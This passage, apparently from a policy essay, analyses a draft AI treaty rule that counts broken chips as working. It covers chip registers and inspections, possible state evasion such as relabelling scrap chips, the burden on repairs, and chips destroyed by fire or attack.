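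The rule is part of a strict system of physical control. States would have to keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. They would give the technical body a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Except in emergencies, they could move chips only after giving at least 14 days' notice and receiving approval.

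The draft treaty's limits are far too tight to include a failure allowance. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do the smallest training run the treaty would prohibit. At the same speed per chip, the 39 servers that A could barely hide would need about 37 days if they contained H100s, and the 154 servers in B would need 9 to 10 days. Even the state with excellent repairs could therefore hide a serious violation within the ordinary variation in its breakdowns.

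Counting broken chips as working answers several of the objections. An operator gains nothing by overstating failures, because any chip it calls broken must still be in the building or have a destruction certificate. Operators that neglect their chips don't get a larger allowance. The rule is the same for every state, and smuggled chips get no special treatment. The verifier doesn't need anyone's failure rates, but it needs a complete inventory, which some operators might consider more sensitive.

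This equal treatment would burden states with many failures more. If one in ten failures permanently disabled a chip, State A would collect about 200 dead chips every 90 days and State B more than 500. Each state would have to store and guard them until someone certified their destruction. If another agreement limited the total number of working chips a state could have, its dead chips would count toward that limit until then.

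Repairs could also become slower. The draft prohibits salvaging or reselling the components of broken chips without authorization. A technician could probably still move a working chip from one server to another in the same facility, but would need permission to take memory from a dead chip to repair a damaged one. Operators that can't buy new parts depend most on this kind of repair.

An operator would have to give 14 days' notice before sending a damaged chip to an outside workshop, so a one-week repair would take at least three weeks. The workshop might also need to become a declared facility, because broken chips count as working ones. Seventeen broken H100s would exceed the limit for an undeclared site, and the Shenzhen repair firms can handle far more than that in a month.

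The rule also depends on inspectors being able to visit sites. If a chip stops reporting and nobody can visit, the verifier can treat it as functional but still can't tell whether it is on a shelf or in a secret data center. Scher and colleagues chose physical concentration because today's chips have limited security features, and they think remote controls that are hard to defeat might take another two to five years to develop. If such controls later replaced most inspections, the verifier would again have to decide how many non-reporting chips to expect.

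Inspectors would also need a reliable way to identify a dead chip, because it may no longer be able to sign an attestation. An operator could buy scrap chips from a repair firm, relabel them with the serial numbers of its working chips, hand them over for destruction and keep the working ones. Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods of destruction to a future annex, and identity checks would presumably belong there too.

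Some chips can't be handed over because a fire or an attack has destroyed them, as may have happened at the Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Article V has no exception for these chips. Read literally, it would count them as working until the technical body found a way to certify that they were destroyed.
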